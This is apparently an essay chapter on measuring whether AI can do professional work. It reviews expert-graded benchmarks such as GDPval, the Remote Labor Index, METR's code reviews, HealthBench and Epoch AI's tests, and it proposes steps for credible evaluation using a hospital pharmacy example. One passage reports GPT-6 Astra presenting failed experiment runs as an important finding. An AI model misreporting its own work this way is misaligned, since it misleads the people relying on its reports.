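People's estimates remain much higher than anything in the trials. In a survey by METR (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Looking back to March 2025, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, although the first trial was measuring a slowdown at the time. These two results could both be right, because the trial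 involved different people and measured speed rather than value.

METR has doubts about the survey's estimates, however. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively explains this by saying that they knew about the first trial and had corrected for it. If so, they were more careful because they had seen people's estimates checked against measured times, which most job holders never see.

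People can judge their own speed accurately and still misjudge the whole job. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI made programmers more productive without a matching rise in the firms' output. Where firms used AI agents, colleagues spent longer reviewing code and asked for changes to more of it. A programmer who produces code quickly may not notice the backlog waiting for review. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

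### A study with two occupations

None of these forecasts separates what people know about a job from what they have to lose. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* asked AI specialists and non-specialists about the same list of occupations, but had no finished work to check their answers against. A better study would have people from two occupations judge AI's work in both, then compare their judgments with a separate panel's.

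A study could use hospital pharmacists and property lawyers, because both produce written work that clients can't easily check and few people have done both jobs. The researchers would collect real assignments, such as reviewing a patient's medicines before discharge or reporting to a buyer on the legal problems with a house. For each assignment, they would get one answer from an AI working alone and another from a working professional. Everyone who judged the answers would also see the original documents.

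Before reading anything, each pharmacist and lawyer would estimate how many of 100 AI answers in each field the panel would accept. They would then read a selection of answers from both fields and decide whether each was good enough to use without redoing it. Half the participants, chosen at random, would know which answers came from AI, and the rest would judge blind. At the end, everyone would make the same estimates again.

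The panel would consist of experienced pharmacists and lawyers who took no other part in the study. They would judge only their own field, separately and blind. The researchers would pay participants more the closer their answers came to the panel's verdicts. Unlike an ordinary survey, this would give a pharmacist a financial reason not to say that no machine could do her job just because she found the idea comforting.

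Each view predicts a different result:

| View | Predicted result | Does it depend on knowing which work is AI's? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell sound work from plausible work | People accept too much AI work from the other field | No |
| Outsiders don't realise what the job involves | First estimates for the other field are too high, and fall once people have read the assignments | No |
| Job holders protect their own job | People reject too much AI work from their own field | Yes, and pay should reduce the error |
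| Job holders are judging by old tools | First estimates for their own field are too low, and rise once people have read the answers | No |

Studying two occupations helps rule out the possibility that AI is just worse at one of them. If only pharmacists took part, and they rated AI lower in pharmacy than in property law, AI might be worse at pharmacy. But if lawyers also rated AI lower in property law than in pharmacy, that explanation couldn't account for both results.

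The result might well be mixed. Suppose the panel accepts 60 of 100 AI answers. Outsiders from the other field accept 85, whether or not they know the source. Job holders accept 60 when they judge blind, but only 45 when they know the source. In ordinary conditions, where both groups know the source, they would be 40 points apart, 25 because outsiders accept too many answers and 15 because job holders accept too few.

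The panel could be wrong too, because pharmacists may share habits that do nothing for patients. The researchers could guard against this by including answers with errors that nobody would defend, such as a dangerous combination of drugs or a missed right of way across a garden. They should also ask the blind judges to guess which answers came from AI, because a pharmacist who can usually tell isn't really judging blind.

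These assignments would cover only the written part of each job, so a good result wouldn't show that AI is ready to be a pharmacist. But the researchers could repeat the study every year with the newest model and fresh assignments. If the outsiders' overestimate fell from 25 points to five in two years, the outsiders would have been wrong about AI only briefly. If it stayed at 25 while the models kept improving on other tests, AI would still be failing at the parts of the job that outsiders can't see.

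## What happened when people from the job set and graded the test

Nobody has run that study, but several teams have had people from an occupation choose the tasks, grade an AI's work on them, or both. The best AI scored under 3% on one of these tests and about 82% on another.

These scores are better evidence of readiness than exposure scores because an AI had to do the work. However, the teams did not ask outsiders to predict the results, so the tests cannot show how much anyone had misjudged AI's readiness.

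### Comparing AI's work with a professional's

OpenAI released a test called GDPval in September 2025. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that OpenAI began with the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Professionals then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

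In one task, the AI has to act as a police department's firearms training coordinator and write the chief a report on buying new rifles. In another, it works for a medical equipment maker and has to quote a price to a possible client, using a price spreadsheet and some international standards it must look up. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average.

Experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 48% of the time. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%.

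This is some of the best evidence for the opposing view, because the graders worked in these jobs and graded blind. Professionals who think AI can't do tasks like these as well as a colleague are usually wrong.

The experts may have given some credit for appearance, though. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 was more accurate. Brand and Burnham say that little is known about what OpenAI did to make the graders judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance.

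A few tasks have also become easier over time. About 5% are set at a date that has now passed. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho argues more broadly that people who design AI tests want to run them quickly and automatically, so they choose tasks that are "clean" and "close-ended", unlike most real work. That isn't entirely fair to GDPval, since OpenAI paid experts to do the grading, but its tasks are still clean in that the instructions and files contain nearly everything the AI needs, apart from what it can find online. The AI never has to work out which of four spreadsheets is current, or call a client who has asked for two incompatible things.

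Ho also points out that AI caught up with the professionals while its effect on the economy stayed small. This is weaker evidence against the test, because employers can be slow to adopt something that works.

### Whether a client would accept the work

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that they hired 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and collected 550 projects from them. The final set has 240 projects, including some from elsewhere, and covers work such as designing products, editing videos, arranging music and drawing up plans for buildings. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours.

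The AI gets the brief and its accompanying files. Three evaluators then decide by majority whether its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators are a mix of trained workers and subject experts, so some of them grade work outside their own field. They also know which version is the freelancer's, because they use it as their reference.

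In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, which is six out of 240. The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but that is less impressive than it sounds. If two people each passed 3% of projects completely at random, they would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything:

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94

So the agreement figure doesn't show that the evaluators could recognise acceptable work. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of AI work that the evaluators passed, which better guards against passing unacceptable work.

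The evaluators knew which work was the AI's, which could have made them harsher, but many of the failures were too obvious for bias to matter much. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Other failures were harder to spot. The Washington Post (2026) describes a client who wanted a digital version of a hand-drawn floor plan. The best AI produced a tidy drawing with rooms, walls and doors that a reader could easily take for a simpler version of the freelancer's. It was completely wrong, but a reader would find the mistakes only by comparing it with the client's sketch. In another project, an AI made a dashboard of world happiness data that looked adequate at first glance, but some countries had no data and some legend colours were wrong.

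The scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave results for three newer models:

| Model | Projects passed by human evaluators | Projects passed by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | not reported |

The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Even if the model had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the other models.

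Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better working conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also criticised their work and sent it back for changes. The longer time limit can't explain most of the rise, because an earlier Claude model scored only about 4% after the testers extended the limit. Fable 5's lead may come partly from its budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models. The testers gave it more because it costs more to run and they wanted it to be able to finish.

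The AI judge in the table was meant to save money on human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety adjusted it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as people had, 3.3%. When it graded two newer models, it passed two to three times as much work as the human evaluators did. Its grading resembled that of someone outside the occupation who had learned to spot the older models' mistakes but didn't recognize new kinds.

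In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model that should have produced it was a misshapen mass without any surface detail. A judge would have to open the 3D file in the right program to find this out, and today's AI is still weak at using such programs.

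The July results also give a reason to distrust intuitions about which jobs are hard for AI. AI did no worse on projects that had taken people a long time than on quick ones. It took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. Dreyfuss and Raux found much the same with ChatGPT and maths questions.

Newer models would probably score higher on the index. Clumsiness with visual software was one of the main causes of failure, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But even a score of 100% would not mean an AI was ready to be a freelancer. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so it doesn't test whether the AI can find out what a client wants when the brief is vague.

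### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to need human graders less than interior design does, because programmers write automatic tests to check whether their code works. METR, which ran the trial of experienced developers using AI, compared these tests with human judgment in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 of the tasks that the developers had chosen for the trial, and its code passed the developers' tests on 38% of them.

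METR's researchers then read the code to see whether a project could merge it, meaning add it to the official version. None of it was ready to merge. Even the code that passed every test would have needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes of human work. It often did what the task required, but it lacked proper tests or documentation of its own, or was written in a style that would make it hard for others to maintain.

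With 18 tasks and one model, METR couldn't say how common this was. In its much larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems in a standard programming test. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed some human solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They were evidently stricter or less consistent than the projects had been at the time, and METR allowed for this when it estimated that half of the AI's passing solutions would fail. This check matters for the other tests too. The Remote Labor Index counts the freelancer's version as a success by definition, so it doesn't show how often a second freelancer with the same brief would satisfy the evaluators.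 If a second freelancer would satisfy them 70% of the time, an AI that passes 15.8% of the projects is closer to a typical freelancer than it looks.

The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage by giving it only one attempt, while a person who sends code to an open-source project usually gets comments and a chance to fix it. Some of the rejected code might have been acceptable after a round of comments, though someone would still have had to write them.

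### Criteria written by physicians

Physicians set the standard differently in *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test containing 5,000 conversations about health, such as a message from someone who has found a neighbour unconscious. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the AI's reply. Each criterion can add or subtract up to ten points. A reply to that message might gain points for saying to call an ambulance and lose points for leaving that advice to the end.

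The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and wrote more than 48,000 different criteria. Another AI, GPT-4.1, rather than the physicians, checked whether each reply met each criterion. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, earned 60% of the points. Later in 2025, GPT-5 scored 46% on the thousand hardest conversations, compared with 32% for o3.

To check its AI marker, GPT-4.1, OpenAI asked physicians to judge whether replies met 34 widely applicable criteria. The physicians often disagreed with each other, even though they only had to say whether a reply met a written criterion. In five of the seven subject areas, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. So it was a reasonable substitute for one physician, partly because the physicians disagreed too much to set a high standard.

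This makes an AI marker easier to justify for HealthBench than for the Remote Labor Index. Physicians had already done the hard part, which was deciding what a good reply should contain. The marker only had to check a few paragraphs for that content, rather than open a 3D model and notice that the bathroom was missing.

Physicians also wrote their own replies, and without help from AI they scored lower than the best models. This also supports the opposing view, but the gap may partly reflect how the test is scored. A long reply can meet more criteria than a short one, and physicians don't normally type several paragraphs of advice to patients.

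HealthBench has no pass mark, and nobody had to decide whether they would send a reply under their own name. A reply that earns 60% of the points might need only a few additions before a physician would happily send it, or it might leave out the most important warning.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI's staff have tested AI on their own work three times in 2026. They know the work and study AI for a living, so neither ignorance of the job nor reliance on an outdated chatbot should distort their judgment.

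Ho made the first attempt in February, with three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done. An AI passed if its work was good enough that he would want to use it.

Ho asked an AI agent to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. It soon produced a working site that looked impressive. But many of its predictions were very different from the real model's, and the site had no way to compare two sets of assumptions. Ho knew what the numbers should have been, but most visitors would not have known they were wrong.

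The second task was to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had the data and Ho's earlier articles as examples, but its draft left out some of the survey's questions and gave explanations the data didn't support. Ho sent about 40 comments over two rounds. The model fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to start again.

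The last and dullest task was copying a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site and Epoch AI's own website, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste the text. Another managed the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ho chose the tasks and graded the results, knowing that an AI had done the work. He spent no more than an hour getting AI to do each task, and he admits that some people could have got more out of it. But he had no obvious wish to prove that AI was hopeless. He gave it an even chance of doing the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the start of 2029. He expected AI to manage the website before the article, though he found the article much easier himself.

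Ho didn't think that passing all three would make an AI ready for his job. Once it could prepare good podcast questions, for example, the difficult part would be asking good follow-ups during the conversation. He warned that people who assume "job X is just doing Y" and then predict when AI will be able to do Y will probably expect automation too soon. This mistake is the third explanation for overestimating AI, and Ho had just tried to avoid it in his own job.

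Epoch AI ran a larger test in October, with six models and 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, experiment planning and research on data centres. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%. If a person had submitted any of the models' work, colleagues would have rejected it or asked for changes.

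One of the mistakes shows why mostly correct work can be unusable. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it limited the length of their replies so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't check the set-up would have been misled, however well the report was written.

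Hong and colleagues also planned to include a basic chart-making task, but removed it because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. This is good evidence that the staff weren't marking AI down to protect themselves, since they gave it part of their work once it met their standard.

Removing the task also makes the result look worse for AI. If a test drops each task that AI learns to do, models will fail all the tasks that remain, no matter how much of the job they can do. The failures show that AI can't do all of Epoch AI's work, but the number of failed tasks is a poor measure of how much it can do.

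In November Hong tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard AI tests, so the index didn't reflect the 17-point gap between them on this organisation's work. But none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The same work can therefore be good enough or not, depending on whom the AI would replace. An organisation that already sends such work to contractors and has staff who check it could use the AI in the same way, but for now it would still need those staff.

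The November models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings in their results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to find and correct their mistakes.

### Why the scores are so far apart

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top scores on the Remote Labor Index (4%) and on APEX-Agents (30%), a test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham thought it might also beat the record of 74% on GDPval. Since the model was the same, the difference in scores has to come from the tests.

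| Test | What the score counts | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Comparisons with a professional that the AI wins or ties | 48% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 65% (October 2026) | about 82% (November 2026) |
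| GDPx | Mixture of complete passes and partial credit | 12% (early November 2026) | 19.3% (late November 2026) |

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work in each test. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had to be able to see or hear the finished product, so its projects are mostly visual or musical. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* likewise attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. Neither set is a fair sample of everything people do on a computer, so a score of 15.8% doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of remote work.

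Some teams look for hard tasks on purpose. The professionals who wrote APEX-Agents used language models to make their tasks harder. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields in which a better AI would be especially valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from the O\*NET list of occupations. They want a test that can still separate the best models, so low scores are an advantage. But someone who wants to know whether AI is ready for an ordinary accounting job would learn little from tasks picked because AI fails at them.

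The tests also differ in how much information the AI gets. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, someone has already gathered the relevant files and written down what the client wants. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find the right documents among duplicates, unfinished work and files about other clients. In Epoch AI's tests, it has to learn the house style from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic this way, it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read.

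Better instructions might have prevented these failures, but working out what to explain is part of the job. If Epoch AI had explained exactly what it wanted, the model might have produced a clean chart, just as translation models did far better once they had seen the rules. The people who wrote GDPval's tasks had years of experience and used it to decide which spreadsheet to attach and which standards to mention. An employer who wanted the same results would need someone who could prepare the work as well as they did.

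GDPval also measures something different from the other tests, because its experts choose between two pieces of work. The share of comparisons an AI wins could therefore be higher or lower than the share of its work that an employer would use. Suppose an AI and a professional each write a report for an insurer, and both get the date of the accident wrong. The expert may prefer the AI's report because it is clearer, so the AI wins even though no insurer could use its report. If both reports are good but the professional's is slightly better, the AI loses even though the insurer would have accepted its report.

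Partial credit can make an even bigger difference. Two AI systems could both score 65% on a 100-task test, one by doing 65 tasks perfectly and failing the other 35 completely, and the other by meeting 65% of the criteria on every task. An employer could hand over 65 tasks to the first system, if someone knew which ones, but none to the second. On Epoch AI's tests, every model was like the second system, at least on the tasks that remained.

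Grading criteria can also miss what makes work unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the Remote Labor Index and found that a design could satisfy every item but still fall below a professional standard, so they asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead.

GDPx shows how much the scoring rules matter within a single test. In law and finance, an AI normally gets no credit unless it completes the whole task. The main ranking also counts a biology or cybersecurity task as failed when an AI company's safety filters stop the model from attempting it. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out the fields affected by the filters and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking could be the right one. For a biologist who needs the work done, a refusal is as useless as a wrong answer, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the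 ability.

All-or-nothing scoring hides progress until the work is good enough to pass. When every agent was still failing at least 97% of the freelance projects, Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators which of two failed attempts was closer to acceptable. Newer models generally did better than older ones. A freelancer who looked only at the pass rate in October 2025 would have had little warning that it would be six times as high by July 2026.

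## How to build an evaluation that domain experts find credible

The same AI model can get very different scores on two tests of professional work, and an accountant could fairly ask what either score has to do with accounting. Psychologists would call this a question about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. They developed the idea for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Readiness is similar, because nobody can watch an AI handle every case that could come up in a job.

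*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model tests from papers at leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers compared results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. Many tests also used questions chosen because they were easy to obtain, which can distort a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

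The review stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published themselves. Its 29 reviewers were specialists in AI, so they could see that a paper had no statistical test but might not have noticed that a nursing test left out the handover.

### Experts can trust a bad test and reject a good one

Domain experts would notice the missing handover, but their approval doesn't make a test sound. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of prescription review built from textbooks for training clinical pharmacists. A committee of experienced pharmacists checked the questions, and a pharmacist who read them would probably think they were fair. When 27 pharmacists took a 100-question version, the best models matched or beat them on some kinds of question.

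Real patients are harder for models than textbook questions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenAI model on the records of 277 patients and had a clinician judge its advice. The model flagged a problem for all 206 patients whose prescriptions had one, but its full answer, including what to do, was correct for only 46.9% of the 277. About 14% of its failures were factual errors. The rest were errors about the patient's situation, how much certainty was justified, or how the health service works. The two studies used different models, so the test isn't the only reason for the gap, but a textbook question usually comes with the relevant facts already picked out.

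Experts can also reject a sound test. The university counsellors in Theodore Sarbin's study might well have objected to being compared with a simple formula, but the formula predicted grades as well as they did. Test designers therefore need experts to identify what an outsider would leave out, while guarding against the experts' own mistakes.

### Eight steps

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
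| 1. Sample work that people have actually done, not listed tasks | Testing the job as a manual describes it |
| 2. Interview several experts about hard incidents | Missing cues that experts use without mentioning them |
| 3. Keep the missing context and the interruptions in the task | Doing part of the job for the AI |
| 4. Fix the acceptance standard before anyone sees the AI's work | Changing the standard to suit the result |
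| 5. Mix in human work and grade blind | Marking work down because an AI did it, or expecting more of AI than of people |
| 6. Measure how well the graders agree | Mistaking one grader's preferences for the profession's standard |
| 7. Record how long it takes to repair failed work | Treating a small slip and a useless answer as the same failure |
| 8. Publish what the test left out | Letting readers apply the score to work that nobody tested |

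Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI could check prescriptions for patients going home. Now, a ward doctor writes the list of medicines and a pharmacist checks it.

**Sampling the work.** Virginia Career VIEW's careers page *Pharmacists* says pharmacists review prescriptions "to assure accuracy" and judge their suitability. Someone writing a test from that line might show the AI a prescription and ask whether the doses were right. In *Pharmaceutical Analysis of Inpatient Prescriptions*, Butruille, Cirnat and colleagues (2025) watched 16 French hospital pharmacists check prescriptions for 140 patients. The pharmacists spent 91% of their time looking for information, and only 37.5% of it on the list of prescriptions. They spent much of the rest reading medical records and blood results.

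The checks also varied a lot. About 13% were quick, with the pharmacist looking only at the list. The hospital should therefore draw its cases at random from recent discharges, including routine ones, because a test made up of the worst cases would underrate an AI that could handle routine work. In this example, the hospital draws 120 cases, gives 60 to the AI and has its own pharmacists check the other 60.

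**Finding the cues.** The hospital then uses the critical decision method to interview six pharmacists about discharges that nearly went wrong. It could also film them at work and play the recording back to prompt them, as *Thinking in Pharmacy Practice* did.

Suppose a pharmacist remembers a man whose medication list included ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, twice, at 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. A trainee took this for a mistake and wanted to delete the smaller dose. The pharmacist looked at the ward chart and saw that the consultant had raised the dose to 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. The two entries added up to the dose on the chart, a cue that no task list would mention. The model that Normand and colleagues tested made the trainee's mistake when given a 56-year-old woman's record with the same two doses, and recommended stopping the smaller one.

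Pharmacists use many cues like this. In *Community pharmacists' decision-making patterns in clinical prescription checking* (Elgebli, Hall and Phipps, 2025), 12 pharmacists in England thought aloud while checking three made-up prescriptions. One was for a 39-year-old woman and didn't mention pregnancy, but all 12 inferred from clues such as her age and the combination of drugs that she might be pregnant.

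To turn the ramipril story into a test case, the hospital writes two versions of the same patient, both with the same prescription listing 1.25 mg and 2.5 mg. In one version, the chart shows an increase to 3.75 mg, so the right answer is to leave the prescription alone. In the other, the doctor meant to replace 1.25 mg with 2.5 mg but forgot to delete the old entry, so the patient would go home on too much. The hospital gives credit only for getting both right, so an AI can't pass by objecting to every duplicate or by ignoring them all. It reports these pairs separately from the 60 random cases because they are deliberately hard.

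An evaluation should keep the context in which experts do the work. In a test of hospital pharmacy, for example, the AI gets the records a pharmacist could open, including the irrelevant pages. If something is missing, the AI has to ask for it, and a member of staff playing the ward doctor answers. The test should also include interruptions that change the right answer, such as a blood result that arrives halfway through and shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. It doesn't need to copy the noise of a dispensary, because a ringing phone probably won't distract an AI.

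Leaving out context can make AI look worse as well as better. Normand and colleagues had only coded records, without doctors' written notes. A frail 80-year-old woman had stopped four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them. The clinician thought this was wrong for someone so frail. A note about what the woman wanted from her treatment might have led the model to agree.

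Before anyone sees the AI's checks, the graders agree on a written standard for what they would sign off. The standard has to be specific, because pharmacists who spot the same problem often respond to it differently. One prescription in Elgebli and colleagues' study was for a 65-year-old man and contained naproxen, a painkiller that can cause stomach bleeding. Ten of the 12 pharmacists noticed the risk. Of those ten, four would have withheld the prescription and called the prescriber, four would have supplied it with advice, and two thought the man needed no protection if the prescription was a one-off.

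Each grader should also note the problems in a prescription before reading anyone's check of it. The clinician in the NHS study saw the model's output while judging patients, and agreed with it 95.7% of the time on whether there was a problem. The model often changed its answer when rerun, and the researchers estimate that a fresh run would have matched the clinician's verdicts only 87.8% of the time. An unbiased clinician should agree with both runs about equally often, so seeing the output probably influenced the verdicts.

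Including human work in the evaluation shows how strict the graders are. The hospital puts all 120 checks, from both the pharmacists and the AI, into the same format, shuffles them and doesn't tell the graders which ones came from the AI. METR's study of AI-written code included human code for the same reason. Pharmacists miss things too. In Elgebli and colleagues' study, only three of the 12 noticed that a child's prescription came with the wrong device for an inhaler.

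**Measuring agreement.** Raw agreement can make graders look better than they are, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If *pₒ* is how often the graders agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two pharmacists each accept 80% of the checks. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree 84% of the time, Cohen's kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The hospital should review the cases they disagreed about before it trusts any overall score.

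An evaluation can measure how long it takes to find and fix the AI's mistakes. Suppose the graders reject 12 of the AI's 60 checks. Nine take two minutes each to fix and three take 25 minutes each, for a total of 93 minutes. Finding those 12 requires reading all 60, which takes another 300 minutes at five minutes a check. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to do a check from scratch, reviewing and fixing the AI's work would take 393 minutes, compared with 600 minutes without the AI. The AI isn't ready to work alone, but it could still save about a third of the pharmacists' time, provided they notice the failures as reliably as the graders did.

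The hospital's report should list what it didn't test, such as children's wards, talking to patients, and persuading a busy doctor to change a prescription. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of how to evaluate AI, identifies reporting as a common weakness. Readers also need to see the test's individual cases. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that some faults in a test show up only in individual cases. The hospital can't publish its patients' records, but it could publish the graders' verdicts and some invented cases that resemble the real ones.

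### What 48 out of 60 means

The graders accepted 48 of the AI's 60 checks, or 80%. With a different 60 patients the result would have been a little different. For a share *p* of *n* cases, a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from roughly 68% to 88%. The AI might be failing one check in three or one in eight.

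Comparing the AI with pharmacists is harder still. If the graders accepted 54 of the pharmacists' 60 checks, the pharmacists would be ten percentage points ahead. But the confidence interval for that difference would run from about 23 points in the pharmacists' favour to 3 in the AI's, so the test wouldn't establish that the pharmacists were better.

Sixty cases are even less useful for measuring rare, dangerous mistakes. An AI that makes such a mistake in 5% of its checks has about a 5% chance of completing 60 checks without one. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* reports that at one London hospital, 10 of 509 discharge prescriptions written by pharmacists contained an error. At that rate, a sample of 60 would contain about one, far too few for a comparison.

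### Two checks on bias

The hospital should also have outsiders grade the same 120 checks, using the same documents. These could be managers who might buy the AI or engineers who build such systems.

Suppose outsiders accept 57 of the AI's 60 checks and pharmacists accept 48, a difference of 15 percentage points. Some of this may be because outsiders are lenient about everything. If they also accept 57 of the 60 human checks and the pharmacists accept 54, general leniency accounts for about five points, and the other ten are specific to the AI's work. If that result held up in a larger sample, it would be direct evidence that outsiders overrate AI at this task.

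The difference could also mean the pharmacists were fussy. They should explain each rejection so that a reader can see whether the outsiders missed a dangerous dose or the pharmacists disliked the wording.

The other check is to have the experts write down, before the test, what result would change their minds. A pharmacist might say she would let the AI work alone if the graders accepted its checks as often as her colleagues' and found no dangerous mistake in 300 of the AI's checks. If the AI meets that standard and she still objects, she has to explain what was wrong with the test. She may have a good answer, since people discover faults in a test by running it, but she should be able to say whether the same fault affected the human checks. If an expert says beforehand that no result would persuade her, that is also useful for the hospital to know.

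The people who want to buy the AI should do the same. Otherwise they can dismiss any bad result by saying a better model is coming.

### What it costs

If three pharmacists each spend 15 minutes grading each of the 120 checks, the grading takes 90 hours, not counting the interviews. To measure the AI's success rate to within about five percentage points either way, the hospital would need around 250 AI checks. Grading those and an equal number of human checks would take 375 hours, which the pharmacists would usually spend protecting patients from dangerous medication errors.

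Grading can be much cheaper when experts only have to compare answers with a rubric. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts scored answers to 50 legal tasks for about $221 in total, not including the cost of writing the rubric.

A test that is slow to build may also be out of date before it is finished. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads the organization's work on AI tests, suggested releasing small tests quickly and building on them only if they prove hard enough. The hospital might try ten cases in an afternoon before booking anyone for 90 hours.

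Privacy limits which AI the hospital can test and who can check the results. Normand and colleagues worked inside a secure research system and used models that anyone can download, which were not the strongest available. Other researchers can't simply look up the 277 patients and repeat the grading.

Another hospital might have different rules about when to call the prescriber, and its pharmacists might reject checks that the first hospital's pharmacists accepted. The AI should get the same local rules that a new pharmacist would get. It would also help to have pharmacists from another hospital grade a share of the checks. If they accept many fewer than the first hospital's pharmacists did, readers elsewhere should treat the result as specific to the first hospital's standard.

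### Tests written by AI

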